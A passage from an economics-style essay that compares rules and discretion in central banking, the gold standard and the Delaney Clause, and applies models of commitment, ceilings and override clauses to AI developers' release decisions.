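The bank could do better than both with a more detailed promise: zero inflation on average and a fixed response to each shock, π = −λε/(1 + λ). The loss would be 6 with the small shocks and 10 with the large ones. A shock of −6 would permit inflation of 3, but a shock of +6 would oblige the bank to push inflation down to −3, even though it would then strongly prefer not to. Barro and Gordon found the same feature in their own model and called it "biting the bullet". The bank has to accept surprisingly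 low inflation in good years so that people will not expect high inflation when they set wages. The public also has to be able to observe the shocks, because if only the bank could see them, it could report a bad one every year.

### What a reputation can hold up

If no law forces a bank to keep any of these promises, it does best by making a promise that everyone believes and then breaking it. Without shocks, and with λ still 1 and *k* still 2, the loss is 4 if people expect zero inflation and the bank delivers it. If the bank cheats instead, it chooses inflation of 1, output rises by 1, and the loss falls to 2. If nobody believes the bank, inflation is 2, output doesn't rise, and the loss is 8.

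Barro and Gordon asked whether the fear of losing its reputation could stop a central bank from breaking its promises. In their model, people who catch the bank cheating expect the worst for one period and then trust it again. In the example, cheating gains the bank 2 this year but raises next year's loss by 4, from 4 to 8. If the bank values next year's losses at a fraction *q* of this year's, it keeps its promise when 4*q* is at least 2, so *q* must be at least one half.

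In Barro and Gordon's own model, though, a bank that cares even slightly less about next year than this year will break a promise of zero inflation, so nobody believes the promise. Barro and Gordon assume that each extra point of surprise inflation is as useful as the one before, which makes cheating more attractive. The gain from cheating then equals next year's whole penalty before discounting. A less ambitious promise is easier to keep because the bank gains less by breaking it. The lowest inflation the bank can credibly promise is a share (1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*) of what discretion would produce, where *q* is the weight it gives next year relative to this year. That share is about 5 percent if *q* is 0.9 and a third if *q* is 0.5.

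Reputation works here only because the bank and the public deal with each other repeatedly. If everyone knows which period is the last, the bank will cheat in it, since no punishment can follow. People foresee this, so the bank has no reputation to protect in the period before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Barro and Gordon also admit that they have no satisfactory way to determine how long people will distrust the bank after it breaks a promise. Their result depends heavily on this length of time, because a bank that could restore its reputation at once would have no reason to keep its promises.

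### A stricter banker, and a banker the government can overrule

A government that cannot trust itself might hand the decision to someone with different tastes. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. Let λ_b be the weight she gives to output, smaller than society's λ. She still has discretion, but people expect inflation of only λ_b*k* from her. Society's expected loss is

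λ*k*² + λ_b²*k*² + (λ + λ_b²)σ²/(1 + λ_b)².

A banker with λ_b = 0 would follow the zero-inflation rule, and a banker with λ_b = λ would behave as the government does under discretion. A banker halfway between them, with λ_b = ½, does better than either, with a loss of about 7.2 under the small shocks and 11.7 under the large ones. Rogoff showed that the ideal banker always gives inflation a large but finite weight. In the example, the best λ_b is about 0.31 if σ² is 4 and about 0.48 if σ² is 12, so a country that expects larger shocks should choose a banker who is less strict about inflation.

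| Arrangement (λ = 1, *k* = 2) | Loss when σ² = 4 | Loss when σ² = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero inflation whatever happens | 8 | 16 |
| Full discretion | 10 | 14 |
| Rogoff's banker with λ_b = ½ | 7.2 | 11.7 |
| Zero inflation on average, with a fixed response to shocks | 6 | 10 |

The drawback of this arrangement is that Rogoff's banker does too little in a crisis. After a shock of −6, she lets output fall by 4, while a banker who shared society's preferences would offset half the shock and let output fall by 3.

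*Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* offers a way round this. The government could appoint a banker who shares its concern for output but set her inflation target below the rate it wants, by the amount she will overshoot. In the example, a target of −2 produces average inflation of zero and the full cushion, which matches the bottom row of the table. But everyone, including the banker, knows the target is artificial. It works only if she pursues it anyway, and once wages are settled, the government will prefer that she miss it.

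Lohmann (1992) kept Rogoff's strict banker but let the government overrule her at a fixed cost, which serves as an override cost in the sense used for AI companies. Suppose people expect inflation of 1 and the banker has λ_b = ½. In a year without a shock she chooses inflation of 1, and society's loss is 5. The government would prefer 1.5, which would reduce the loss to 4.5, but if overruling her costs 2, it isn't worth doing for a gain of half a point. After a shock of −6 she would choose inflation of 3, for a loss of 45, while the government would choose 4.5, for a loss of 40.5. Now overruling her would gain 4.5, which is well worth 2. With these numbers the government will step in after any shock worse than −3. (A full solution would also let people expect a little more inflation because of these interventions.)

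The government may never have to overrule her. If the banker sees the threat coming, she can keep control of the decision by raising inflation from 3 to 3.5, where overruling her would gain the government exactly 2. So she resists everyday temptation but gives way in a disaster, and nobody has to list the disasters in advance. But somebody has to set the penalty for overruling her correctly. If it were less than half a point, the government would overrule her every year, and if it were 100, she would be as inflexible as a rigid rule.

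### The gold standard and its wartime exit

Governments used an escape clause long before economists wrote down the theory. Under the gold standard, a country promised to exchange its currency for gold at a fixed price, which stopped it from printing money freely. In *The Gold Standard as a Rule* (working paper 1992, journal version 1995), Bordo and Kydland argue that the promise had an understood exception. A government could suspend payment in gold during a major war, print and borrow what it needed, and return to the old price afterwards. Lenders would accept its paper in wartime because they expected to get gold for it later.

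Britain suspended payments in February 1797, after a run on the country banks and under threat of a French invasion. People expected the suspension to last for months, but it lasted until 1821. After the war ended in 1815, the Bank of England repeatedly asked for postponements, which Bordo and Kydland count as discretion. But Parliament insisted on the old price, despite strong opposition from farmers and from manufacturers around Birmingham, who had suffered from falling prices. Britain suspended payments again in 1914 and returned at the old price in 1925, after another painful deflation.

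The United States stopped paying in gold in 1862, during the Civil War, and issued paper notes called greenbacks. Congress passed a law in 1866 to withdraw them and repealed it two years later. In 1875 it voted, by a majority of one, to set a date for returning to gold, and the country resumed payment in 1879. Through much of this dispute, investors accepted lower interest on bonds that paid in greenbacks than on bonds that paid in gold. That makes sense only if they expected greenbacks to rise in value, so they seem to have expected a return to gold while politicians were still fighting over it.

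Italy's commitment to gold was weaker, and its government paid more to borrow when off gold. Italy abandoned gold in 1866, a year after adopting it, returned from 1883 to 1894, and then left again until 1927. Lenders charged the Italian government over 2 percentage points more than the French government during the first suspension, and almost nothing extra while Italy was paying in gold. In the second suspension the difference fell from 2 points to half a point, as the authorities behaved much as if they were still on gold. This fits the theory, but the countries that kept the promise also tended to have stable politics and sound budgets, which lenders like anyway. Bordo and Kydland say that few countries had stability comparable to England's.

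War made a good trigger because everyone could see it. Bordo and Schwartz (1994) argue in *The Specie Standard as a Contingent Rule* that the exceptions had to be few, simple and transparent, since otherwise a government could do as it liked and claim to be following the rule. The emergency also had to come from outside. A government rarely starts a major war to stop paying in gold, but it can cause a financial crisis through bad policy. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had, so a suspension would look suspicious even when justified. The Bank of England still managed to use a limited exception for banking panics. In the crises of 1847, 1857 and 1866 it had permission to issue more notes than its gold reserves normally allowed, and it withdrew the excess soon afterwards.

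The date of return was much less clear than the start of a war. In Bordo and Kydland's formal version of the rule, a country resumes payment after the same delay in every war. In practice, Britain took about six years after 1815 and again after 1918, while the United States took nearly fourteen after the Civil War. Nobody had agreed on the delay in advance, so every postponement made people wonder whether the government meant to return at all.

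Changes to the rule raised the same suspicion. In 1834 the United States, which then used both silver and gold as money, changed the official ratio between their values from 15:1 to 16:1. The market ratio was about 15½:1, so some correction was reasonable, but this one overshot and drove silver out of use instead of gold. Bordo and Kydland ask whether the overshoot was a mistake or deliberate. At least one historian thought that supporters of President Jackson wanted so many gold coins in use that people would not need the notes of a bank they disliked, and the gold-producing states had lobbied for the change.

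Keeping the promise was not always obviously wise, either. John Maynard Keynes opposed Britain's return to gold in 1925, and the country left gold for good only six years later, so it had little time to benefit from the credibility it had gained through deflation. France let its currency fall and returned to gold in 1928 at a far lower value, which broke the old promise but avoided the attempt to restore pre-war prices.

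### Independent central banks and low inflation

The modern replacement for gold is a central bank that politicians cannot easily order about. Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared industrial countries in the decades after the Second World War and found that those with more independent central banks had lower average inflation, without clearly slower growth or higher unemployment. Binder (2018) used narrative accounts to identify political pressure on central banks and found that, on average, about a tenth of the banks faced it. Pressure was associated with higher and more persistent inflation.

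These are correlations, and they have other plausible explanations. German voters remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 and might have punished any government that allowed high inflation, whoever set interest rates. Those voters would also support an independent bank, so public dislike of inflation could explain both the low inflation and the bank's independence. If so, making a bank independent in a country without that dislike might achieve little. The finding about pressure has a similar weakness, because politicians are more likely to pressure a central bank when the economy is already in trouble.

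A strong reputation does not seem to make lowering inflation painless either. Central banks with excellent reputations have presided over deep recessions to keep inflation down. If people had believed these banks, they should have quickly settled for smaller wage rises, and output should hardly have suffered. Independence also differs from the remedy Kydland and Prescott proposed, a legislated rule, which needs no independent bank to apply it.

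Independence may help for a reason unrelated to the temptation to inflate. *Institutions for Monetary Stability* notes that Rogoff, Lohmann and others all treat that temptation as the main problem, but it favors independence partly because specialists can quickly apply new economic knowledge. If that is why independent banks do well, their success is evidence for well-informed discretion as much as for precommitment.

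Economists also disagree about whom a central bank has to convince. OMFIF's *Central bank credibility* (2026), a commentary from a think tank for central banking, argues that ordinary workers and firms mostly do not monitor whether a central bank is credible, but that financial markets do and can punish it through exchange rates and borrowing costs. If this is right, the wage-setters in Barro and Gordon's model are a poor description of the public, but a few attentive people with money at stake may be enough to make a central bank keep its promises.

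### How much of this applies to an AI developer

The planner's ability to foresee its own temptation carries over best to AI, because a developer can do the same before a launch. The houses on the flood plain also have a close counterpart in the data centers and products that people build around a company's next model. If investors, customers and staff all expect the release, they will have built these by the time the safety results arrive, and stopping will waste them. A company that wants to be able to stop has to make people doubt the release early enough that they build less.

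The inequality *k*² > σ²/(1 + λ) can't settle whether a whole company should follow rules or use judgment, because both sides are large. Launch pressure is strong, and models behave in ways their makers don't expect. The inequality is more useful for individual decisions. Developers may be strongly tempted to skip planned tests before release, but finishing them involves few surprises, which favors a rule. Interpreting a strange result is partly a game against nature, since a model's ability to help someone make a virus does not depend on what its developer promised. That favors judgment, provided that the person judging isn't the one under pressure.

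In the model, a central bank gains nothing on average from its freedom to break promises, because workers foresee the inflation and demand higher wages. No group offsets an AI company's gains from a launch in this way. Even if everyone expects the company to break its promise and release a risky system, it still gets the revenue, though recruits and legislators who relied on the promise may feel deceived. A central bank that understood the theory would want to be bound for its own sake, but a company may not, because much of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people. The pressure to bind it may have to come from them.

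Reputation also supports a company's promise less than it supports a central bank's. Central banks make comparable decisions many times a year, and anyone can check the inflation figures. A developer makes a few major releases, each different from the last, and outsiders may not find out for a long time whether it cut corners. If its leaders believed that one coming model would decide who wins the industry, the promise would be weakest for that model, because they would be close to the last round of Barro and Gordon's game, in which there is no future trust to protect.

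Both the squared losses and the gold standard assume that mistakes can be undone. A central bank can bring inflation down again after a year of excess, and Britain resumed payments after suspending them for 24 years. A developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it can't recover stolen weights or undo an attack that the model made possible. The loss function also treats too much and too little inflation as equally bad, whereas releasing a catastrophic model is far worse than holding back a safe one for six months. Both differences favor stricter limits than the formula suggests wherever a mistake would be permanent.

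Competition makes an escape clause harder to design. A country's return to gold did not let its neighbors take over its economy and could make borrowing abroad easier, whereas a developer that pauses may fall behind its rivals. But an escape clause for dangerous rivals, like the one in the Carnegie primer, resembles the exception for a financial crisis more than the one for war, because the trigger is hard to check and the company may have helped to cause the emergency by racing. Making the clause difficult to invoke, for example by requiring the declaration to state authorities that METR proposed in 2023, could deter casual use even when nobody can check the trigger.

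A company that expects a heavy penalty for breaking a promise may promise less. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, see the cost of reneging as a key reason governments hold back from strong commitments on exchange rates. Raising the penalty for breach can therefore make commitments fewer as well as firmer, at least when they are voluntary.

*The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2002) studies a central bank that has private information about the economy, much as a developer has private test results. A rule that depended on this information would give the bank a reason to misreport it, so the paper's solution is a legal cap on inflation, with freedom to act below it. The stronger the bank's temptation to inflate, the less freedom it should have. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a limit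 that outsiders can check without trusting the company's reading of its own tests, such as a ban on releasing any model before an outside evaluator has finished testing it. Within that limit, the company could act on its private information.

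## One release decision worked through with numbers

This small example uses invented numbers to compare a cap like the one Athey and colleagues recommend with a fixed rule, full discretion and a few other arrangements.

A company is about to release a model and has to choose how permissive to be. Call its choice *a*. Zero is what seemed sensible before testing, perhaps a release to paying customers with strong filters. Higher numbers mean wider access or weaker safeguards, and negative numbers mean more caution. Then the test results arrive. A careful person with no stake in the launch would look at them and choose θ, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between −3 and 3. The loss from a wrong choice is

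*L* = (*a* − θ)²,

so an error of 2 is four times as bad as an error of 1. The company reads the results correctly, but launch pressure makes it choose θ + *b*. To begin with, let *b* = 2.

### A rule, discretion and a ceiling

If a fixed rule holds the company at 0, the loss is θ², which averages 6²/12 = 3. No other fixed number does better, because 0 is the average of θ. Under full discretion the company always overshoots by 2, so the loss is 4. The rule is therefore better, even though it makes no use of the test results. Discretion is better only if *b*² is less than 3, that is, if *b* is below about 1.73. With *b* = 1, the loss under discretion is only 1.

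A ceiling might restrict a new model to vetted customers for the first month and leave the company free to be stricter. Let the ceiling be *c*. The company wants θ + 2, so the ceiling binds whenever θ is above *c* − 2. In all those cases the company chooses *c*, so *c* should equal the average of θ across them. Since θ then lies between *c* − 2 and 3, its average is (*c* + 1)/2, and setting this equal to *c* gives *c* = 1. For other values of *b*, the same steps give a ceiling of 3 − *b*.

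A ceiling of 1 binds two-thirds of the time. When it binds, θ is spread evenly over the four units between −1 and 3, and the average squared error is 4²/12 = 4/3. In the remaining third, the company overshoots by 2 as before. The expected loss is

(1/3) × 4 + (2/3) × (4/3) = 20/9 ≈ 2.22.

This is better than both the rule and full discretion. The ceiling is below 3, even though the best possible test results would justify 3, because this company also asks for 3 when the results justify only 1. Somebody who can't read the results can't tell a justified request from an inflated one.

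A ceiling helps a more trustworthy company too. With *b* = 1, the best ceiling is 2 and the loss is 0.78, compared with 1 under full discretion. In general, the best ceiling lowers the loss from *b*² to *b*² − 2*b*³/9. When *b* is 0.5, the loss falls by less than 0.03, which may not be worth the trouble of drafting a ceiling. When *b* reaches 3, the best ceiling is 0 and always binds, so the company has no discretion.

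### A rule that the company can override

Lohmann's proposal for central banks, a rule that somebody can override at a cost, also fits this example. Suppose the rule is 0 and the company's executives must bear a cost of 16 to depart from it. Obeying the rule costs them (θ + 2)² by their own standards, so they override it only when θ is above 2, which happens one time in six. The expected loss is

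(1/6) ∫ θ² dθ from −3 to 2, plus (1/6) × 4, or 35/18 + 2/3 ≈ 2.61.

A penalty of 16 is the best possible here. Society prefers the company's judgment to the rule when θ is above 2 or below −2, and with this penalty the company overrides the rule exactly when θ is above 2. When θ is below −2, the company's own choice would be stricter than 0, but the executives would gain at most 1 from it, so they follow the rule rather than incur the penalty. A better clause would penalize them only for exceeding the rule, which would lower the expected loss to 2.22, the same as under the ceiling of 1.

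These figures assume that the penalty hurts only the executives. A fine can work this way because the public gets the money, and a public admission might even be useful to others. But if the penalty of 16 consists of months of pointless paperwork, society bears that loss too. The expected loss then rises by 16/6 to 5.28, and the company would do better with no override clause.

*The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps* (Amador and Bagwell, 2013) studies exceptions of this wasteful kind and gives conditions under which a plain cap is still the best arrangement. The conditions are that the difference between the two sides' interests depends on the action, not the private information, that high values of that information are at least as likely as low ones, and that the decider's payoff is no more than twice as sharply curved as society's. The release example meets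 all three. *Money burning in the theory of delegation* (Amador and Bagwell, 2020) shows that wasteful costs can be part of the best arrangement in other settings.

An override clause is more useful when θ might fall far outside the range the drafters expected. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that θ is 9, perhaps because hospitals urgently need the model during an epidemic. A rigid ceiling of 1 would then produce a loss of 64, which raises the expected loss from 2.22 to 3.46. If executives can exceed the ceiling by accepting a penalty of 16, they will do so in the emergency but not in ordinary cases. The expected loss falls to 2.26, or to 2.58 if the penalty is pure waste. A developer that adopts a ceiling should therefore probably attach an override with a penalty large enough to deter everyday use.

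### A decider with less bias and less information

The company could also hand the decision to somebody under less pressure, much as Rogoff proposed for central banks. Suppose she has a net bias of only 0.5 but reads the evidence with random errors of variance *v*. If she takes her reading at face value, the expected loss is

0.5² + *v* = 0.25 + *v*.

She does better than a company under the ceiling of 1 as long as *v* is below 1.97. This allows a typical error of about 1.4 in either direction on a scale only six units long, so she can be much worse informed than the company and still be the better choice. She has to be more accurate when the company is less biased. If the company's bias is only 1, she has to beat 0.78, which requires a *v* below 0.53, or a typical error of less than about 0.7.

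| Arrangement | Expected loss if *b* = 2 | Expected loss if *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule at 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Full discretion | 4 | 1 |
| Best ceiling (1 or 2) | 2.22 | 0.78 |
| Rule at 0 with an override (costing 16 or 4) | 2.61 | 1.89 |
| The same override, if society also bears the cost | 5.28 | 3.22 |
| Outside decider with a bias of 0.5 | 0.25 + *v* | 0.25 + *v* |

### When a ceiling is the best limit

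A more elaborate limit might seem better than a ceiling. For example, the company could have to choose between a very cautious release and a fairly open one, with nothing in between. Economists study such limits as the delegation problem, in which a principal decides what choices to allow a better-informed but biased agent. Bengt Holmström defined the problem in 1977.

Holmström proved that a single unbroken range of permitted choices is best in the setting used here. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) lists the conditions for this result as equally likely states, quadratic losses, and a constant bias. When the agent is always biased upwards, the range needs only an upper limit. The principal here should allow no discretion once the bias reaches half the range of possible states, so the company's discretion disappears at *b* = 3.

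Later work relaxed these conditions. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2005), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, consider a person who knows that he will be tempted to spend too much, but who may also have a good reason to spend, such as an illness. Only he will know how strong the reason is. A minimum level of saving works as a ceiling on his spending. Let θ now stand for his need to spend, with density *f* and cumulative distribution *F*, and let 1 − β be the strength of his temptation. A simple minimum is the best arrangement if and only if

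(1 − β)θ*f*(θ) + *F*(θ)

keeps increasing up to the level of need at which the minimum begins to bind.

The condition is that larger needs must not become rare too quickly. If they do, forbidding some middling amounts of spending can help. People who would have chosen those amounts must then spend either a little less or a little more, and most will spend less where smaller needs are much more common. The condition always holds when every need is equally likely, as in the release example. It also holds for nearly any distribution if temptation is weak enough. As temptation grows, the best minimum rises.

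Amador and colleagues also explain why the limit should bind even for people with real needs. Some people want to spend more than the greatest possible need could justify, so the limit can stop them without losing useful flexibility. The company in the example does this whenever θ is above 1, because it then asks for more than 3. The best limit is even stricter, for both the person and the company. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, correct two other results in the paper and show that the best arrangement can make people with the greatest needs waste some of their money.

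Alonso and Matouschek (2008) find in *Optimal delegation* that a single range is best when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. Athey and colleagues rely on two conditions for their inflation cap. The first is that the central bank wants more inflation when its private information θ is higher. The second, in their main example, is that (1 − *P*)/*p* falls and *P*/*p* rises as θ increases, where *p* is the density of θ and *P* its cumulative distribution. In the release example these ratios are 3 − θ and θ + 3, so the second condition holds. Athey and colleagues conclude that the bank should have no discretion if its temptation is severe and its private information unimportant.

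These results assume that nobody can pay the decider to choose well. Athey and colleagues acknowledge that if central bankers cared about their own wages, a suitable contract could remove the problem, as Carl Walsh showed in 1995, but such contracts are rare at best. In the release example, a fee of 4 for each unit of permissiveness would have the same effect. The company would then minimize (*a* − θ − 2)² + 4*a* by choosing exactly θ. But someone would need the power to charge this fee and would have to know that *b* is 2.

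### Harm that nobody can undo

The example so far leaves out the possibility of waiting, which matters when harm is permanent. Suppose that releasing a model today would bring benefits of 10, with a 10 percent chance of also causing irreversible damage of 60. Release is worth

10 − 0.1 × 60 = 4.

The company could instead spend six months finding out whether the model is dangerous. The delay would reduce the benefits to 8, but the company would then release the model only if it was safe, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2.

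An ordinary cost-benefit test would approve the release today, because its average net benefit of 4 is greater than zero. But releasing today loses the chance to learn first. Waiting gives up 2 in nine cases out of ten and avoids a net loss of 50 in the tenth, so it gains 5 − 1.8 = 3.2 on average. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open "option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, published the classic analyses in 1974, with a focus on irreversible environmental damage.

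With these benefits and this damage, waiting six months is better than releasing today if the chance of disaster is above about 4 percent. Releasing today is better than never releasing if that chance is below about 17 percent. If the chance is between those figures, a company that compares only "release" with "don't release" will approve a model that it should have held back for six months.

With these numbers, a rule of delay is better than a permanent ban. A ban is worth 0, less than even an immediate release. But delay is better than immediate release only if it produces information. If the company waits six months and learns nothing, it gets 8 − 6 = 2, less than if it had released the model at once. If the tests never raise a false alarm, waiting is better as long as they catch at least about two in five dangerous models. A rule of delay should therefore specify what the company will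 try to find out and when the delay ends, or it may become an unintended ban.

If the decision were left to the company's judgment, it might not wait. Suppose it would pay for only 20 of the 60 in damage, and strangers would bear the rest. Releasing today is then worth 10 − 2 = 8 to the company, compared with 7.2 from waiting, so its executives could decide to launch even if they understood option value perfectly.

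### Complications

Nobody knows *b* in practice, but choosing the wrong ceiling adds fairly little to the loss. If the drafters choose a ceiling of 1 because they think *b* is 2, but it is really 1, the loss is 1 instead of 0.78. If they make the opposite mistake and choose a ceiling of 2 for a company with *b* = 2, the loss is 2.5 instead of 2.22, still lower than under either the fixed rule or full discretion. Amador and colleagues also allow the strength of temptation to be uncertain and find that a simple minimum remains best under a similar condition.

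The override is more sensitive to the bias. Its best penalty is 4*b*², which quadruples when the bias doubles. A company with *b* = 1 would never accept a penalty of 16, so the clause would be useless to it in ordinary cases. If the penalty were only 4, a company with *b* = 2 would override the rule half the time, and the loss would be 3.5.

The company may also bias the evidence. Suppose it promises to choose whatever the tests warrant, but only its own staff can interpret the tests. It can report θ + 2, follow its report, and produce the same loss of 4 as under full discretion. A ceiling avoids this problem, provided that outsiders can check how permissive the release is. An outside decider is more vulnerable if she relies on evidence from the company. With *v* = 0.5 her expected loss is 0.75, but if the company can bias the evidence by about 0.8, her expected loss is no lower than under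 the ceiling.

The evidence in the example is also free, whereas real tests take money and staff time. Ball and Gao point out that an agent with little control over a decision has little reason to learn more about it. A company that must choose 0 whatever its tests show may put little effort into testing. In their model, if the bias is small enough, the best limit combines a cap with a gap, which rules out choices close to the one the agent would make if it had learned nothing. A developer under such a limit could not fall back on its usual release plan, and would need good evidence to know whether to be stricter or more open. Under some assumptions about the cost of information, the principal even prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one, because the gap then harms her less.

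An earlier version of the savings paper extended its results to several periods, assuming that each period's needs are independent of the last. Evidence about a company's successive AI models is unlikely to be independent in this way, since a dangerous ability in one model will probably appear in the next. Halac and Yared study the same choice between commitment and flexibility for a government whose shocks persist.

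Competitors would change the example most. If they already sell equally dangerous models, one more release adds less harm, and θ may be higher. But a company under launch pressure will be quick to believe this, so an outsider would struggle to tell a higher θ from a higher *b*. Competitors also reduce the company's reward for waiting. If they take half the market during the six months, the benefits of a later release fall from 8 to 4, and waiting is worth 3.6 to the company, less than the 4 from releasing today. The public may still be better off if the company waits, since customers can buy from competitors in the meantime. But if the competitors' models are equally dangerous, the delay prevents little harm unless they wait too.

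## The Delaney Clause: a food-safety rule that outlived its evidence

The fixed rule in the release example is firm because it does not depend on test results. The Delaney Clause, which the US Congress added to food law in 1958, depends on only one finding, whether an additive causes cancer in people or animals. If it does, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may not approve it, however small the dose or useful the additive. Congress enacted almost the same wording for colorings in 1960.

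For hazards other than cancer, the law sets a standard under which FDA must be reasonably certain that an additive will do no harm, considering how much of it people eat and how well animal results apply to humans. The Delaney Clause allows judgment only in deciding whether an additive causes cancer. Once agency scientists conclude that it does, the ban is automatic. *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause* (Merrill 1988) lists some of the questions they must settle first, such as whether tumors in one sex of one species are enough and whether benign tumors count.

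### Why Congress preferred a ban

In 1955 FDA allowed residues of the pesticide Aramite, a known carcinogen, on some crops at one part per million, because an expert committee thought that amount harmless. Congressman James Delaney told a House hearing that the decision had opened a door to carcinogens, and that the door "should be slammed shut and locked." FDA withdrew the allowance in December 1958, after further feeding studies that the committee had recommended.

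FDA's parent department at first saw no reason to single out cancer. It dropped its objection when Congress accepted a redraft that counted only appropriate tests, and by 1960 its secretary, Arthur Flemming, was defending the ban. The D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a leading decision on the clause, quotes him. Scientists could judge whether a substance caused cancer in animals, he said, but after that "the limits of judgment have been reached", because nobody knew how to find a safe dose. Other witnesses thought a group of scientists could safely approve minute amounts, but the House committee rejected this idea because it would weaken the clause.

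Flemming's argument is good if, as he assumed, the evidence can't distinguish a safe dose from a dangerous one. In that case, discretion mainly gives lobbyists someone to persuade. Banning colorings also seemed to sacrifice little, since Delaney thought their only value was "eye appeal". Flemming promised to come back to Congress if scientists ever found a sound basis for setting safe doses. But the clause did not require him or his successors to check whether they had, and his premise does not appear in its text.

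### How the evidence changed

The clause applies to substances that count as additives and cause cancer. Better chemical analysis greatly increased the number of substances it might cover. Until 1955, chemists usually reported a pesticide residue below 0.05 parts per million as zero. Merrill cites a government estimate that the smallest measurable amounts had fallen by up to seven orders of magnitude since 1930. In a survey from 1980 to 1982, FDA researchers found 60 chemicals in 120 foods, and chemists using 1955 methods would probably have missed 39 of those chemicals. Better detection can therefore bring more substances under the clause even if the food has become no more dangerous.

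Toxicologists were also testing more substances. The cosmetics industry told the D.C. Circuit that scientists knew of four human carcinogens in 1958 and 37 in 1978, plus more than 500 substances that caused cancer in animals. Many occurred naturally in ordinary food or formed when people cooked it. The epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto estimated that nearly a third of cancers were related to diet, but attributed no more than 1 percent to chemical additives.

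FDA coped with the clause partly by deciding that it didn't apply. Industrial chemicals called PCBs had leaked into rivers, and a literal reading of the law might have made all contaminated fish illegal. FDA therefore reasoned that a contaminant with no function in food could not be a "food additive". It also allowed peanut butter to contain traces of aflatoxin, a mold poison that probably causes liver cancer. According to Merrill, the agency never explained why the clause permitted this. By 1988 FDA had relied on the clause to refuse a substance only four times.

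### Saccharin, two dyes and four pesticides

Saccharin, a sweetener sold since the early 1900s and particularly useful to diabetics, was harder to exempt through definitions. After studies found tumors in rats, FDA proposed in 1977 to ban it. The public protested, and within months Congress blocked the ban without changing the clause. It imposed an 18-month moratorium, which it renewed repeatedly, and required a warning label. Researchers later traced the tumors to a process in the rat bladder that they did not expect to occur in people, and Congress dropped the label requirement in 2000.

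Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, two cosmetic dyes, had no such public support. Both caused cancer in laboratory animals, but a panel of government scientists estimated the lifetime cancer risk to a user at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. In 1986 FDA approved both, arguing that the law does not concern itself with trifles. It suggested a general cutoff of one in a million, a risk the D.C. Circuit compared to that of eating one peanut with the permitted level of aflatoxin every 250 days.

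If all of the roughly 240 million Americans alive at the time had used both dyes for life, the panel's worst-case estimates imply a total of about 0.01 cancers from the orange dye and about 27 from the red dye. "Trivial" fairly describes the risk to each user of either dye, but it less obviously describes the red dye's total effect.

The D.C. Circuit accepted that the risks were trivial but struck down the approvals "with some reluctance". Congress had given FDA discretion over every hazard except cancer, and the judges thought the exception was deliberate. The court said that the agency should ask Congress for relief if the results were undesirable, and added that "that moment may well have arrived".

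The Ninth Circuit faced the same question about pesticides in *Les v. Reilly* (1992). Under the law at the time, a pesticide residue that was legal on grapes could remain in raisins unless drying concentrated it beyond the limit for grapes, in which case it counted as an additive and the clause applied. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that four pesticides it had already approved caused cancer, but it kept the approvals because it thought the risk negligible. The court set this decision aside and, like the D.C. Circuit, left any change to Congress.

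### How a strict rule can increase risk

The D.C. Circuit gave a hypothetical example of how the ban could backfire. A manufacturer barred from using a dye with a one-in-20-million cancer risk might switch to one that doesn't cause cancer but carries a one-in-10-million risk of another harm. The switch would double the risk, but it would be legal because the standard for other hazards allows small risks. As far as the judges could tell, nobody had pointed this out to Congress.

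The best-known analysis of this problem is the National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987), subtitled *The Delaney Paradox*. As the Ninth Circuit summarized it, whether a pesticide concentrates during processing may have little or nothing to do with how likely it is to cause cancer. The clause could therefore ban a weak carcinogen that concentrated in raisins and allow a stronger one that did not. FoodReview, a US Department of Agriculture magazine, reported that about 20 percent of the study's estimated dietary cancer risk came from the processed forms of crops, 35 percent from the raw forms of the same crops, and 45 percent from foods that EPA considered to have no processed form, such as milk and red meat. On those figures, even perfect enforcement in processed food would have left about four-fifths of the estimated risk. According to GAO, Congress's audit agency,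 EPA's policy was to cancel a pesticide's approval for raw food if it could not be approved for processed food, which extended the ban's reach.

Older products also had an advantage. EPA had approved the four pesticides in *Les v. Reilly* before it had evidence that they caused cancer, whereas a new pesticide with a positive cancer test had no existing approval. Merrill, citing the National Research Council, thought FDA had probably been more willing to find cancer in tests of new additives than of familiar ones. If a new pesticide is safer than the one farmers already use, refusing it increases the risk. The Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices* reports that EPA administrator William Reilly gave a similar warning about removing low-risk products already on the market. EPA officials thought the ruling might lead to bans on at least 32 pesticides.

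In 1996, Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act, which exempted pesticide residues from the clause and set a single safety standard for residues on raw and processed food. The Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* points out that other food additives remained subject to the clause, although many newspapers reported that the act had repealed it.

### Red No. 3 and the decisions of 2026

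In 2018, the FDA banned several synthetic flavorings that it considered safe, while chemically identical natural flavors stayed on the market (Food and Drug Law Institute, *Food Additive Reform*).

In 1990, FDA concluded that the dye Red No. 3 caused thyroid tumors in rats and ended its approval for cosmetics. The agency left a separate approval for food in place, so manufacturers could put the dye in candy but not in lipstick. In November 2022, the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI) and others petitioned FDA to apply the clause. Two years later, CSPI complained in its *Request for immediate action on the color additive petition* (2024) that FDA still had not ruled.

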